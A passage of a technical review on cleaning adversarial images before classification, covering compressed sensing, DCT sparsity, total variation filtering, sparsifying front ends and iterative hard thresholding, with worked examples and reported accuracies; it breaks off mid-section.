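# Cleaning adversarial images by sparse signal recovery before classification

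## Adversarial images and the recovery of sparse signals

An adversarial image is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly so that an image classifier, a neural network that assigns labels such as "panda" or "stop sign", mislabels it. The altered picture usually looks the same as the original to a person. One family of defences uses signal processing, treating the altered picture as a clean picture plus an unwanted signal. Clean pictures have a regular structure, which is also what lets a photograph fit into a small file. An algorithm can use this structure to estimate the clean picture and pass the estimate to the classifier. The mathematics comes mostly from compressed sensing, a theory from the mid-2000s about rebuilding signals from incomplete or corrupted data.

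### Perturbations and how to measure them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change to an image that most increased a network's prediction error, and found that a barely perceptible change could make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the effect did not depend on one particular training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that shallow classifiers that just take weighted sums of the pixels have the same weakness.

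An attacker who has the network's parameters can find such a change using the gradient of the network's loss. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's output is from a given label, and its gradient gives the direction in which to move each pixel to lower it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes several attacks. One of them, the fast gradient sign method, picks a wrong label and shifts all pixels at once by the same small amount, each in the direction that brings the output closer to that label. The paper's own attacks search more thoroughly for the smallest change that works. In one extreme case, they fooled a large network that classifies photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

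This weakness can appear even without training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved this for two-class convolutional networks (the usual architecture for images) with random weights. For a typical input x with d entries, an adversarial example lies at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, which is roughly the size of a single entry and essentially the nearest possible. The output at x is at most a constant in size, the gradient there has at least a constant length, and the gradient hardly changes nearby. One step of constant length along the gradient therefore moves the output past zero and flips the label, with probability at least 0.95. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from one layer to the next, and smooth activation functions, so it does not cover the popular ReLU.

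To put the defender's problem in symbols, write the clean image as a list x of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel of a greyscale picture. The attacker adds a list e of the same length, the adversarial perturbation, and the classifier receives

y = x + e.

The defender sees y, and knows neither x nor e.

Researchers usually limit the attacker in one of three ways. An l0 budget caps the number of changed pixels but not the size of each change. An l2 budget caps the Euclidean length of e, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. An l-infinity budget caps the change to any one pixel but lets the attacker change every pixel. If the attacker brightens one pixel by 0.3 and darkens another by 0.4, then e has l0 size 2, l2 length √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and l-infinity size 0.4. The table compares this perturbation with two others on an image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in total).

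| Perturbation | l0 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels change, by +0.3 and −0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel brightens by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The last perturbation is the smallest of the three in l-infinity and by far the largest in l0. So a defence that works under one budget may be useless under another, and a figure for robust accuracy (the share of test images that a system still classifies correctly under attack) means little unless it is reported with the attack and its budget. Carlini and Wagner add that none of the three distances matches human perception perfectly. Each is still useful. For example, Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, point out that many physical attacks fit the l0 model, such as graffiti-like marks on a road sign, patterned spectacles that defeat face recognition,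 and a patch that makes a classifier label an image as a toaster. These attacks can change a limited area by any amount.

### Why images need few cosines

The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, rewrites an image as a sum of cosine patterns of different frequencies. For a row of n pixels x₀, …, xₙ₋₁, the coefficient for frequency j is

cⱼ · Σᵢ xᵢ cos(πj(i + ½)/n),

with c₀ = √(1/n) and every other cⱼ = √(2/n). For a two-dimensional image one applies the formula along each row and then along each column. The transform loses nothing. It is a change of coordinates that preserves Euclidean length, and running it backwards returns the image exactly. If F stands for the transform, then x̂ = Fx is the list of coefficients and x = F⁻¹x̂.

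A row of four pixels shows what the cosine transform does. If all four have brightness 0.6, the first coefficient is 1.2 and the other three are zero, so four nonzero pixels become one nonzero coefficient. If the first pixel is 1 and the rest are 0, the coefficients are about 0.50, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.27, so one nonzero pixel becomes four nonzero coefficients. Most of what follows depends on this difference.

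Photographs behave more like the flat row, because brightness changes slowly across most of a scene. Bafna and colleagues note that JPEG compression depends on this, since it essentially keeps the large DCT coefficients and drops the rest. In *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling*, Candès and Wakin (2008) expanded a megapixel image in wavelets (localised ripples, related to the cosine patterns), kept the 25,000 largest coefficients and set the other 97.5% to zero. The resulting image was hardly distinguishable from the original.

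A vector with at most k non-zero entries is k-sparse. The DCT coefficients of real images are compressible, meaning that a k-sparse vector approximates them well, though they are almost never exactly sparse. For a vector v, let the head v_h(k) be the vector that keeps the k entries largest in absolute value and sets the others to zero, and let the tail v_t(k) be the remainder, v − v_h(k). In an example from *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* (Dhaliwal and Hambrook, 2019), v = (4, 5, −9, 1) has v_h(2) = (0, 5, −9, 0) and v_t(2) = (4, 0, 0, 1). The length of the tail divided by the length of v, here about 0.37, measures how far v is from being 2-sparse. Since the DCT preserves length, the distance between an image and its reconstruction from the k largest coefficients equals the length of the discarded tail.

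Keeping only the largest coefficients of y does not, in general, remove the perturbation. A single pixel with an extreme value spreads over all the cosine patterns, as the bright dot did above, and if the value is extreme enough, it changes which coefficients are largest. Bafna and colleagues give this as the reason compression alone fails against l0 attacks. To do better, an algorithm has to look for an image and a perturbation that together explain y, which requires a way to search for sparse explanations.

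### Compressed sensing

Candes, Romberg and Tao (2004), in *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, begin with a puzzle from medical imaging. Some scanners record the Fourier coefficients of an image (its content at each frequency) only along a few lines through the centre of the frequency plane. They took a standard test image and kept the coefficients on 22 such lines, with 512 samples on each. Setting the missing coefficients to zero gave a picture with severe artefacts. They then searched all the images that matched the samples for the one with the least total variation, roughly the amount of change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, and this recovered the original image exactly.

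Their theorem explains a simpler version of this. Suppose a signal of length N is zero except at a few unknown positions, and we observe its Fourier coefficients at randomly chosen frequencies. With high probability we can recover the signal exactly if the number of non-zero entries is at most a constant times the number of observed frequencies divided by log N. The proven constant is small, but in their simulations recovery succeeded more than half the time with one non-zero entry for every four observed frequencies, and more than 90% of the time with one for every eight.

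Donoho's *Compressed Sensing* (2006) studied signals that are compressible in a known basis, the relevant case for photographs. It showed that about N log m measurements of an image with m pixels allow a reconstruction about as accurate as one from the N most important coefficients. The measurements are random mixtures of the whole image and can be taken without knowing in advance which coefficients are important.

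Finding a sparse signal by searching for the one with the fewest non-zero entries that fits the data is impractical, because the search has to try one set of positions after another. For a signal of length 1,000 with 250 non-zero entries, there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible sets. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, note that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

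The remedy is to minimise the l1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, instead of the number of nonzero entries. To see why this favours zeros, suppose we know only that two numbers a and b satisfy a + 2b = 2. The solution with the smallest sum of squares is a = 0.4, b = 0.8, while the one with the smallest sum of absolute values is a = 0, b = 1. Squaring penalises one large entry more than several small ones with the same total, so it favours spreading. With absolute values, each unit adds the same amount to the sum whichever entry it belongs to, so the sum is smallest when only b, which has the larger coefficient in the equation, is nonzero. The l1 norm is also convex, so any locally best solution is the best overall, and standard linear programming software can find it.

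Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, had already given this method its name. Their problem was a different one. They had the complete signal s and a dictionary, a collection of more waveforms than the signal has samples, so that many combinations of waveforms add up to s. Basis pursuit chooses the combination whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values:

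minimise ‖α‖₁ subject to Φα = s,

where the columns of Φ are the waveforms. One of their test signals consisted of a single spike, a sine wave and four short wave packets. Minimising the sum of squares smeared it over a great many waveforms. Basis pursuit found the six components.

### The restricted isometry property

Whether the l1 method finds the right answer depends on the matrix that turns the unknown signal into observations. The standard condition comes from Candes and Tao. A matrix M has the restricted isometry property of order k, with constant δ, if

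(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Mv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every k-sparse vector v. (Some authors, including Bafna and colleagues, leave out the squares, which changes the constant but not the idea.) In words, M nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector. It cannot do so for all vectors if it has fewer rows than columns, since such a matrix sends some non-zero vectors to zero. The property requires that none of those vectors be sparse.

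This property helps because it can guarantee that the sparse solution is unique. Suppose two k-sparse signals v and w produce the same observations. Their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries, and M sends it to zero. If M has the property of order 2k with δ below 1, the left-hand inequality forces the difference to have length zero, so v and w are the same signal. Uniqueness alone does not guarantee that the l1 method will find this signal, but Candès and Wakin state that it will if δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, at order 2k. Random matrices satisfy this condition with overwhelming probability once they have on the order of k log(n/k) rows.

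In *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005) extended the theory to cover the noise in real observations. They require the solution to match the observations only to within a tolerance ε in Euclidean length. If the signal is sparse, the noise has length at most ε and the matrix is good enough, the reconstruction lies within Cε of the truth, where C is about 8.8 for one reasonable value of the isometry constant. For a compressible signal, the bound gains a second term that depends on the tail. The theorem assumes nothing about the noise except its length, so it holds even if an adversary chose the noise. They also argue that no method can do fundamentally better against arbitrary noise, since even someone who knew where the non-zero entries were would be left with an error of about ε.

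### What changes when every pixel is visible

A defender has every pixel of y, unlike someone with a fast scanner and too few samples. If the unknowns are just the DCT coefficients, the matrix is square and preserves all lengths, so its isometry constant is zero and the restricted isometry property holds trivially. A bound like Cε is also much less impressive here. Getting within nine times the noise level is remarkable when most of the data are missing, but if the attacker has an l2 budget of ε, y is already within ε of the clean image.

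The defender knows y but not how it divides into image and perturbation. This is closer to the problem of Chen and colleagues, where the signal is fully observed but can be represented in many ways. Bafna and colleagues write the observed image as y = F⁻¹x̂ + e and treat x̂ and e together as the unknown. That gives n equations in 2n unknowns, with a dictionary of all the cosine patterns and all the single pixels. The restricted isometry property is now a nontrivial condition, because the combined matrix has twice as many columns as rows.

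Candes and Tao studied a closely related problem. They encode a message of n numbers as a longer list of m numbers, an adversary corrupts some entries by any amount, and the receiver minimises the sum of absolute errors to recover the message. With m = 2n, recovery worked in their experiments when fewer than about 17% of the entries were corrupt, but their theorem guarantees recovery only up to about 0.02% corruption. They call their bounds overly pessimistic, and a gap this large is a reason not to use guarantees in this field to predict performance, whether good or bad.

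Spikes and waves can be separated because they look so different. Candès and Wakin measure how similar two bases are by their coherence, the largest correlation between a member of one and a member of the other, scaled to lie between 1 and √n. Single pixels and Fourier waves have the minimum coherence of 1, so a single wave cannot be mistaken for a few pixels, but a larger group of waves can be mistaken for a group of pixels. Candès and colleagues describe a signal of √n equally spaced spikes whose Fourier transform is also √n equally spaced spikes. A defender who received this signal could not tell whether it was an untouched image made of √n waves or a black image with √n altered pixels. Any guarantee has to limit the number of waves and altered pixels enough to rule out such cases.

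Perturbations that cover the whole image are even harder to handle, since e is then no longer sparse in pixels. In the last row of the table, every pixel brightens by 0.1. This changes only one DCT coefficient, by 2.8, and leaves the attacked image as compressible as the clean one. A uniform change in brightness may well not affect a classifier, but an attacker can build other smooth patterns from the few cosines that the image already uses, and sparsity alone gives no basis for removing them. Bafna and colleagues state that under an l-infinity budget no algorithm can recover the large coefficients well in their setting.

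### Attacks with and without knowledge of the defence

These limits hold for any attack, but experimental results also depend a good deal on whether the attacker accounts for the defence. Let C be the classifier and g the cleaning step applied to the input beforehand, so that the defended system computes C(g(y)) on input y. In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker ignores g and looks for a small e that makes C(x + e) wrong, and the defender then cleans the result. In an adaptive attack, the attacker looks for a small e that makes C(g(x + e)) wrong. Non-adaptive attacks are easier to run because they need only existing software and the undefended network. Bafna and colleagues tested their defence with non-adaptive attacks, and say that these attacks were not designed to reverse engineer it.

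Such tests can only put an upper bound on a system's robustness. Results from a weak attack reveal little about how well a stronger one would do. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then designed three new attacks, one for each of the distances above, and succeeded on every image they tried.

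Adversarial training is an alternative to cleaning the input. It leaves the input unchanged and trains the network on adversarial examples generated against the network as it learns.

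## 2017 and 2018: Filtering images and keeping only their largest coefficients

The earliest cleaning steps used existing tools for compressing and denoising photographs. JPEG was an obvious choice because it already discards most small DCT coefficients. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that recompressing an attacked image often restored much of the lost accuracy when the perturbation was small and came from the fast gradient sign method. Recompression was not enough for larger perturbations. Over the next two years, researchers tried stronger filters, and one group developed a theory of why sparsity should help.

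### Total variation minimisation

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five cleaning steps on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three were simple: cropping and rescaling the image, reducing the number of brightness levels, and JPEG. Image quilting rebuilt the picture from small patches of clean photographs. The remaining one came from compressed sensing. It drops each pixel with probability one half and rebuilds the whole image from the pixels that are left, by solving

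minimise ‖m ⊙ (z − y)‖₂ + λ · TV(z) over all images z.

Here y is the attacked image, m is a mask with a 1 at each kept pixel and a 0 at each dropped one, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The first term keeps z close to y at the kept pixels. The second is the total variation, which Candes and colleagues minimised in their scanner experiment, weighted by λ (0.03 in these tests).

Minimising total variation is another way of preferring sparse explanations. As Needell and Ward (2012), in *Stable image reconstruction using total variation minimization*, explain, the total variation is the l1 norm of the list of differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimising it favours an image in which most differences are zero. Photographs come close to this except at edges. Take a row of six pixels that crosses an edge: 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8. It has one non-zero difference and a total variation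 of 0.6. An attacker who shifts each pixel by 0.05 can turn it into 0.25, 0.15, 0.25, 0.75, 0.85, 0.75. Now all five differences are non-zero and the total variation is 0.9, so removing the ripple lowers the penalty. The edge survives because one step of 0.6 costs no more than three steps of 0.2, whereas a penalty on squared differences would favour the blurred version. (The version in Guo and colleagues' formula differs a little. It adds up the Euclidean lengths of the differences between whole neighbouring rows and columns.)

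Guo and colleagues reason that the rebuilt image loses the perturbation because perturbations tend to be small and localised. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the fast gradient sign method changes nearly every pixel. Dropping half the pixels leaves the other half just as corrupted, and the smoothing has to remove the perturbation that remains. The procedure also has no recovery theorem. Needell and Ward proved that total variation minimisation can recover an image with an error proportional, up to a logarithmic factor, to the noise plus the tail of the differences, but their proof is for measurements constructed from matrices with the restricted isometry property. A random sample of single pixels doesn't meet this condition, since a one-pixel detail at a dropped position doesn't affect the data.

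Guo and colleagues tested their filters on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network that labels 76% of clean test images correctly. Three of the four attacks fooled it on nearly every image, and the fourth, the fast gradient sign method, on 80–90%. All the attacks were non-adaptive. When they filtered the attacked images with total variation minimisation or quilting, the unchanged network classified 30–40% of them correctly. Averaging its predictions over 30 random crops gave 40–60%, but the network had been trained on cropped images and not on the output of the other filters.

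They therefore retrained the network on filtered images and attacked it again, giving the attacker access to the retrained network but not to the cleaning step. The Euclidean length of the perturbations averaged 6% of that of the image. With total variation minimisation, accuracy was 66% on clean images, 31% under the fast gradient sign method, 41% under its iterative version, 45% under DeepFool (an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary) and 48% under Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack. The defence recovered a good part of the accuracy but lowered it by about ten points on clean images. Oddly, the fast gradient sign method did the most damage, although it is cruder and takes only a single step. Perhaps the iterative attacks fit their perturbations so closely to one network that even moderate smoothing spoils them, in which case some of the gain comes from the attacks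 being fragile.

Guo and colleagues expected total variation minimisation to resist adaptive attacks too, because it is random and hard to differentiate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack that overcomes both obstacles.

### A comparison of filters

Total variation minimisation requires solving an optimisation problem for each image. Most of the alternatives transform the image to another basis, shrink or discard some of the coefficients, and transform it back. *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (Shaham, Garritano and colleagues, 2018) compared several of these on 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, using two public networks, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4, without retraining either.

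Shaham and colleagues' low-pass filter takes the Fourier transform of each colour channel and keeps only the frequencies inside a circle of radius 65. Wavelet approximation replaces the image with a coarser version that has a quarter of the pixels, then enlarges it again. Unlike these two methods, principal component analysis (PCA) computes its basis from the image itself. It treats the rows of the image as data points and keeps the 36 directions in which they vary most. A patchwise version does the same with patches of 13 by 13 pixels and keeps 13 directions. JPEG divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, applies the DCT to each, divides every coefficient by a constant that depends on its frequency, and rounds the result to the nearest integer, which sets many high-frequency coefficients to zero. Shaham and colleagues set the JPEG quality to 23 out of 100, which is severe compression.

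The last filter, soft thresholding, shrinks every wavelet coefficient c towards zero by a fixed amount t:

η(c) = sgn(c) · max(0, |c| − t).

With t = 1, soft thresholding turns the coefficients 5, −2 and 0.4 into 4, −1 and 0, while hard thresholding gives 5, −2 and 0. For random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on n samples, the usual threshold is t = σ√(2 log n). Donoho proved that soft thresholding is then optimal in a worst-case sense over signals. His theorem gives a defender little assurance, because an attacker can choose noise that is not Gaussian.

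Every filter cost some accuracy on clean images, as this table from Shaham and colleagues shows.

| Cleaning step | Inception-v3, clean images | Inception-v4, clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| Soft thresholding | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| Wavelet approximation | 90.1% | 93.3% |
| JPEG | 88.3% | 91.2% |
| Low-pass filter | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| PCA | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Patchwise PCA | 73.0% | 81.1% |

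Under non-adaptive attacks on Inception-v3, JPEG did as well as or better than the other filters at most perturbation sizes. Soft thresholding came second overall, but did better than JPEG against large perturbations from the fast gradient sign method. The filters had been tuned for exactly this setting, so the results may overstate how well they all work. Perturbations computed on Inception-v3 transferred poorly to Inception-v4. Unless the perturbation exceeded about 8% of the image's length, it did little harm, and none of the filters helped.

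They then tested two adaptive attacks. The first filters the gradient to concentrate the attack on components that the cleaning step will keep. If the columns of D are the retained basis patterns, the filtered gradient is DDᵀ∇J, where J is the network's loss. The second, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced, runs the image through the cleaning step, computes the gradient at the cleaned image, and applies it to the original as if the cleaning step had changed nothing. JPEG again held up best against both. Each attack took only a single step, however, which weakens this evidence. The filtered attack also took the sign of the filtered gradient, which puts back some of the components that the filter had removed.

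Guo and colleagues had instead found JPEG to be a weak defence when they retrained the network on compressed images and attacked the retrained network. They also used much milder compression, at a quality of 75. Both the milder compression and the attack on a network adapted to JPEG would make JPEG look less effective. The choice of basis may also matter. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that JPEG2000, a later format that uses wavelets instead of cosines, protected a classifier better than JPEG, especially at high compression.

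### What an attacker can do to a linear classifier

These experiments give no reason to expect that a filter will work on the next attack. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (2018), Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues looked for such a reason in the simplest case, a linear classifier with two labels. The classifier has one weight wᵢ for each of the N pixel values xᵢ. It computes the score w·x, the sum of the products wᵢxᵢ, and picks a label according to whether the score plus a constant is positive.

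If the attacker adds e, the score changes by w·e. Under an l-infinity budget of ε, the best choice is to move every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, e = ε sgn(w). Each pixel then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the score changes by

ε‖w‖₁ = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_N|).

If the weights have average size μ, this is about εμN. High-dimensional classifiers are so vulnerable because changes too small to see in any one pixel add up over thousands of pixels.

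The defence is a sparsifying front end. It expresses the attacked image in an orthonormal basis of patterns ψ₁, …, ψ_N, keeps the K coefficients that are largest in absolute value, sets the rest to zero, and transforms back. Suppose that the clean image is exactly K-sparse in this basis and that the perturbation does not change which K coefficients are largest. Then the image passes through intact, and the only part of e that gets through is its projection onto the K kept patterns,

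Pe = Σ (ψₖ·e) ψₖ, summed over the kept patterns.

The score changes by w·Pe, which equals e·Pw because P is an orthogonal projection. For the attacker, the defence therefore has the same effect as replacing the weights w with Pw.

A non-adaptive attacker still uses e = ε sgn(w). The change in the score is then the absolute value of a sum of K terms,

ε |Σ (ψₖ·sgn(w)) (ψₖ·w)|.

To estimate the remaining damage, Marzi and colleagues assume that the weights are independent random draws from one distribution with mean and median zero. Multiplying out one term gives products of the form wᵢ sgn(wⱼ). These average to zero for different pixels, while for the same pixel the product is |wᵢ|, which averages to μ. Because each pattern has length 1, every term averages μ, and the sum of the K terms averages Kμ. The variance of the sum is at most K(σ² + μ²), where σ² is the variance of a weight, so for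 large K the sum stays close to its average. The damage therefore falls from about εμN to about εμK, or K/N of its original size.

An adaptive attacker uses e = ε sgn(Pw), which aims the whole budget at what the front end will keep. The change in the score is ε‖Pw‖₁, and it satisfies

ε‖Pw‖₁ ≤ ε Σ |ψₖ·w| ‖ψₖ‖₁.

With random weights, ψₖ·w is typically about σ, regardless of the number of pixels. The bound therefore depends on the l1 norms of the patterns, which are small for localised patterns and large for those spread over the image. Marzi and colleagues assume that these norms grow no faster than log N, that the largest entry of each pattern shrinks towards zero as N grows, and that the weights are bounded. Under these assumptions, the damage is, with high probability, at most of order K polylog(N), where polylog(N) is some power of log N.

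| Front end | Attack | Perturbation | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Best possible | ε sgn(w) | about εμN |
| Yes | Non-adaptive | ε sgn(w) | about εμK |
| Yes | Adaptive | ε sgn(Pw) | at most order εK polylog(N) |

For an image of 784 pixels with 16 kept coefficients, the non-adaptive attack loses about 98% of its effect. But the theorem holds in the limit of large K. With 16 terms and Gaussian weights, the variance bound allows typical fluctuations of up to 40% around the average.

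### How much the assumptions matter

The basis matters a lot once the attacker adapts. A cosine pattern covers the whole image with entries of size about 1/√N, so its l1 norm is of order √N and the theorem does not apply. One can still estimate ‖Pw‖₁ directly for random Gaussian weights, and with cosines it is about √(K/N) times ‖w‖₁. Keeping 2% of the coefficients then cuts the adaptive damage to about a seventh, compared with a fiftieth for the non-adaptive attack. This is why Marzi and colleagues prefer wavelets to the DCT. The finest wavelets are well localised, but a wavelet that covers A pixels has an l1 norm of about √A, and the coarsest can be as spread out as a cosine.

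The assumption that the kept positions stay the same also has a price. The perturbation can change the coefficient of ψₖ by at most ε‖ψₖ‖₁. Let λ be the smallest kept coefficient of the clean image in absolute value, and let M be the largest l1 norm of any pattern. In the worst case λ drops by εM while a coefficient that was zero rises by εM, so the kept positions are safe if

λ > 2εM.

For patterns that cover all 784 pixels, M can be as large as 28. If ε is 0.1, each of the 16 kept coefficients would then have to exceed 5.6, and the image would need a Euclidean length of more than 22.4. A completely white image has length 28, so hardly any real image would meet the condition. The condition is easier to meet with localised patterns or a smaller K, but a smaller K also discards more of an image that is only approximately sparse. The inequality is sufficient but not necessary, and Marzi and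 colleagues report that it held approximately in their experiments when they kept 1–5% of the wavelet coefficients.

The assumption of random weights is harder to accept. The weights a real classifier learns from images tend to use the same patterns that the front end keeps. In the extreme case where w is made up entirely of kept patterns, Pw equals w, and an adaptive attacker does as much damage as if there were no front end. The factor K/N therefore holds for a typical random classifier, but not necessarily for a trained one.

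The front end's guarantee is also weaker than a guarantee of recovery. The front end passes on whatever part of the perturbation lies in the kept patterns, so the guarantee does not conflict with the negative result of Bafna and colleagues for l-infinity budgets. The cleaned image may still have errors in its large coefficients, but the classifier can be right if those errors do not change its score enough to change its decision.

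### Tests on handwritten digits

Marzi and colleagues tested the front end on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They used a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible, to tell 3s from 7s. They kept 2% of the wavelet coefficients and retrained the classifier on the sparsified images. The budget was ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, or 0.125 on the 0-to-1 scale used elsewhere in this report.

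| Attack | No front end | Front end, 2% of coefficients kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Non-adaptive | 0% | 97.31% |
| Adaptive | 0% | 94.62% |

The undefended classifier got every attacked image wrong. With the front end, its accuracy fell by about one percentage point under the non-adaptive attack and four under the adaptive one, and sparsification did not reduce accuracy on clean images. The order of the results agrees with the theory, and the defence evidently still worked with trained weights on this task.

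In a longer paper, *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with a different wavelet and ε = 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. The defense raised accuracy from 0.25% to 98.37% under the non-adaptive attack and to 95.37% under the adaptive one. With larger budgets or more kept coefficients, the adaptive attack did less damage than the non-adaptive one, because the perturbation changed which coefficients were largest and the attack had therefore targeted the wrong patterns. An attack that recomputed the kept patterns after each update of the perturbation did more damage in these cases. The formula e = ε sgn(Pw) is therefore the best attack only while the positions of the kept coefficients do not change.

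### From linear classifiers to neural networks

A neural network is not linear, but many networks are linear in pieces. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so it acts as a switch that is either on or off. Once all the switches are fixed, the rest of the network only takes weighted sums. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues therefore write the output as

y(x) = w(x)·x − b(x),

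where w(x) and b(x) depend on the image only through the positions of the switches. Writing w′ and b′ for their values after the attack, the output changes by

w′·e + [(w′ − w)·x − (b′ − b)].

The first term has the same form as for a linear classifier, so a front end should shrink it, by the earlier argument. That argument does not apply to the term in brackets, which comes from the switches that flip.

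To show that few switches flip, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues consider an attacker who takes many small steps and prove that, in a large network, nearly all switches keep their positions during one step. The theorem relies on a strong assumption, that for unit i, with weights wᵢ and threshold bᵢ, the step size is smaller than |bᵢ|/‖wᵢ‖₁. In their model ‖wᵢ‖₁ grows in proportion to N, while the weighted input wᵢ·x stays about the same size. For a fixed step size, the thresholds must then also grow with N, which puts every unit far from its switching point from the start. Their observation of few flips per step in a trained network supports the linear picture better than the theorem does, but these flips can add up to many over a whole attack.

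The first results for a network looked very good. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018), a short workshop paper, tested a four-layer convolutional network trained on all ten MNIST digits. With ε = 0.25, an attack based on the locally linear model cut the network's accuracy from 99.38% to 8.87%. A front end that kept 3% of the coefficients raised accuracy to 88.76% against the non-adaptive version of the attack and 84.04% against the adaptive one. Both versions computed the whole perturbation in one step.

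The longer paper used stronger attacks and a smaller budget, ε = 0.2, and kept 3.5% of the coefficients. The front end lowered accuracy on clean images from 99.31% to 98.97%. All the attacks in this table were adaptive.

| Attack | No front end | Front end |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 42.01% | 85.35% |
| Locally linear, one step | 28.43% | 78.27% |
| Iterative fast gradient sign method | 6.34% | 74.97% |
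| Iterative locally linear | 7.36% | 74.38% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 random starts | 5.12% | 61.04% |

Projected gradient descent takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the perturbation back inside the budget whenever it leaves. The attack started from 100 random points for each image and counted as successful if any of them led to a wrong label. With the same number and size of steps and the same approximate gradient, the iterative fast gradient sign method left 75.17% accuracy and projected gradient descent left 64.62%. The random starts seem to account for the difference. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference to the iterative fast gradient sign method. Projected gradient descent lowered accuracy to 61.04% when it also repeatedly recomputed which coefficients the front end would keep.

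Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggest as an explanation that a random start can flip many switches at once. This makes the bracketed term in the formula above large, and the linear theory offers no protection against that term. They say less about changes in the kept coefficients, which is reasonable because the overlap they measured between the kept positions before and after an attack was distributed almost identically for images where the defence worked and images where it failed.

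They also ran Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack against the front end, and accuracy fell to 0.92%. About 94% of the attack images exceeded the l-infinity budget of 0.2, so the result does not contradict the table, but it shows that the front end gives little protection against an attacker who can make larger changes to some pixels. They proposed replacing the fixed wavelets with a basis learned from data, which other researchers later did.

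## 2018: Repairing images in which a few pixels were altered

An l0 attack changes at most t pixels, so the perturbation is sparse. Instead of only weakening it, as a sparsifying front end does, a defender may be able to find it and subtract it. Bafna and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm with a recovery theorem and tested it on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and photographs.

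Bafna and colleagues assume that the DCT coefficients x̂ of the clean image are approximately k-sparse and that the perturbation e is t-sparse. The defender sees y = x + e and knows k and t, but not which pixels changed or by how much. The goal is to estimate x̂_h(k), the k largest coefficients of the clean image. It excludes the smaller coefficients because any method that tries to recover all of x̂ can be off by about the norm of those smaller coefficients, even if the attacker changes a single pixel.

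### What one extreme pixel does to compression

A row of 16 pixels, all of value 1, has only one non-zero coefficient, the constant one, which equals 16/√16 = 4, so k = 1. Suppose an attacker raises one pixel by 10, ignoring the upper limit on real pixel values. The pixels now add up to 26, and the constant coefficient rises to 6.5. The raised pixel also contributes to every other coefficient, but by at most about 3.5. Keeping only the largest coefficient therefore keeps the constant pattern, and every pixel in the compressed row has the value 6.5/4 = 1.625. This removes the spike but leaves every pixel 0.625 above its original value, a sixteenth of the spike's height.

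A larger spike does more damage. If the pixel rises by 50, the constant coefficient is 16.5 and the largest of the others is 17.6, so compression keeps a wave and discards the constant term, which represents the flat image.

In a real image of 28 by 28 pixels, changing one pixel from black to white moves each coefficient by at most 1/14, so a single pixel cannot have an effect this large. An attacker can still shift one coefficient by about 2 by changing thirty pixels whose effects add up.

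### Estimating the picture and the damage in turn

If the defender knew the perturbation, subtracting it and compressing the result would give the k coefficients. If the defender knew the picture, subtracting that from y would reveal the altered pixels. Iterative hard thresholding (IHT) starts with a guess of zero for both and improves each guess with the help of the other:

x̂⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = (F(y − e⁽ⁱ⁾))_h(k)

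e⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = (y − F⁻¹x̂⁽ⁱ⁾)_h(t)

The first line subtracts the previous round's estimate of the damage from the altered image, takes the cosine transform and keeps the k largest coefficients. The second line subtracts the previous round's estimate of the picture from the altered image and keeps the t largest pixels of what is left.

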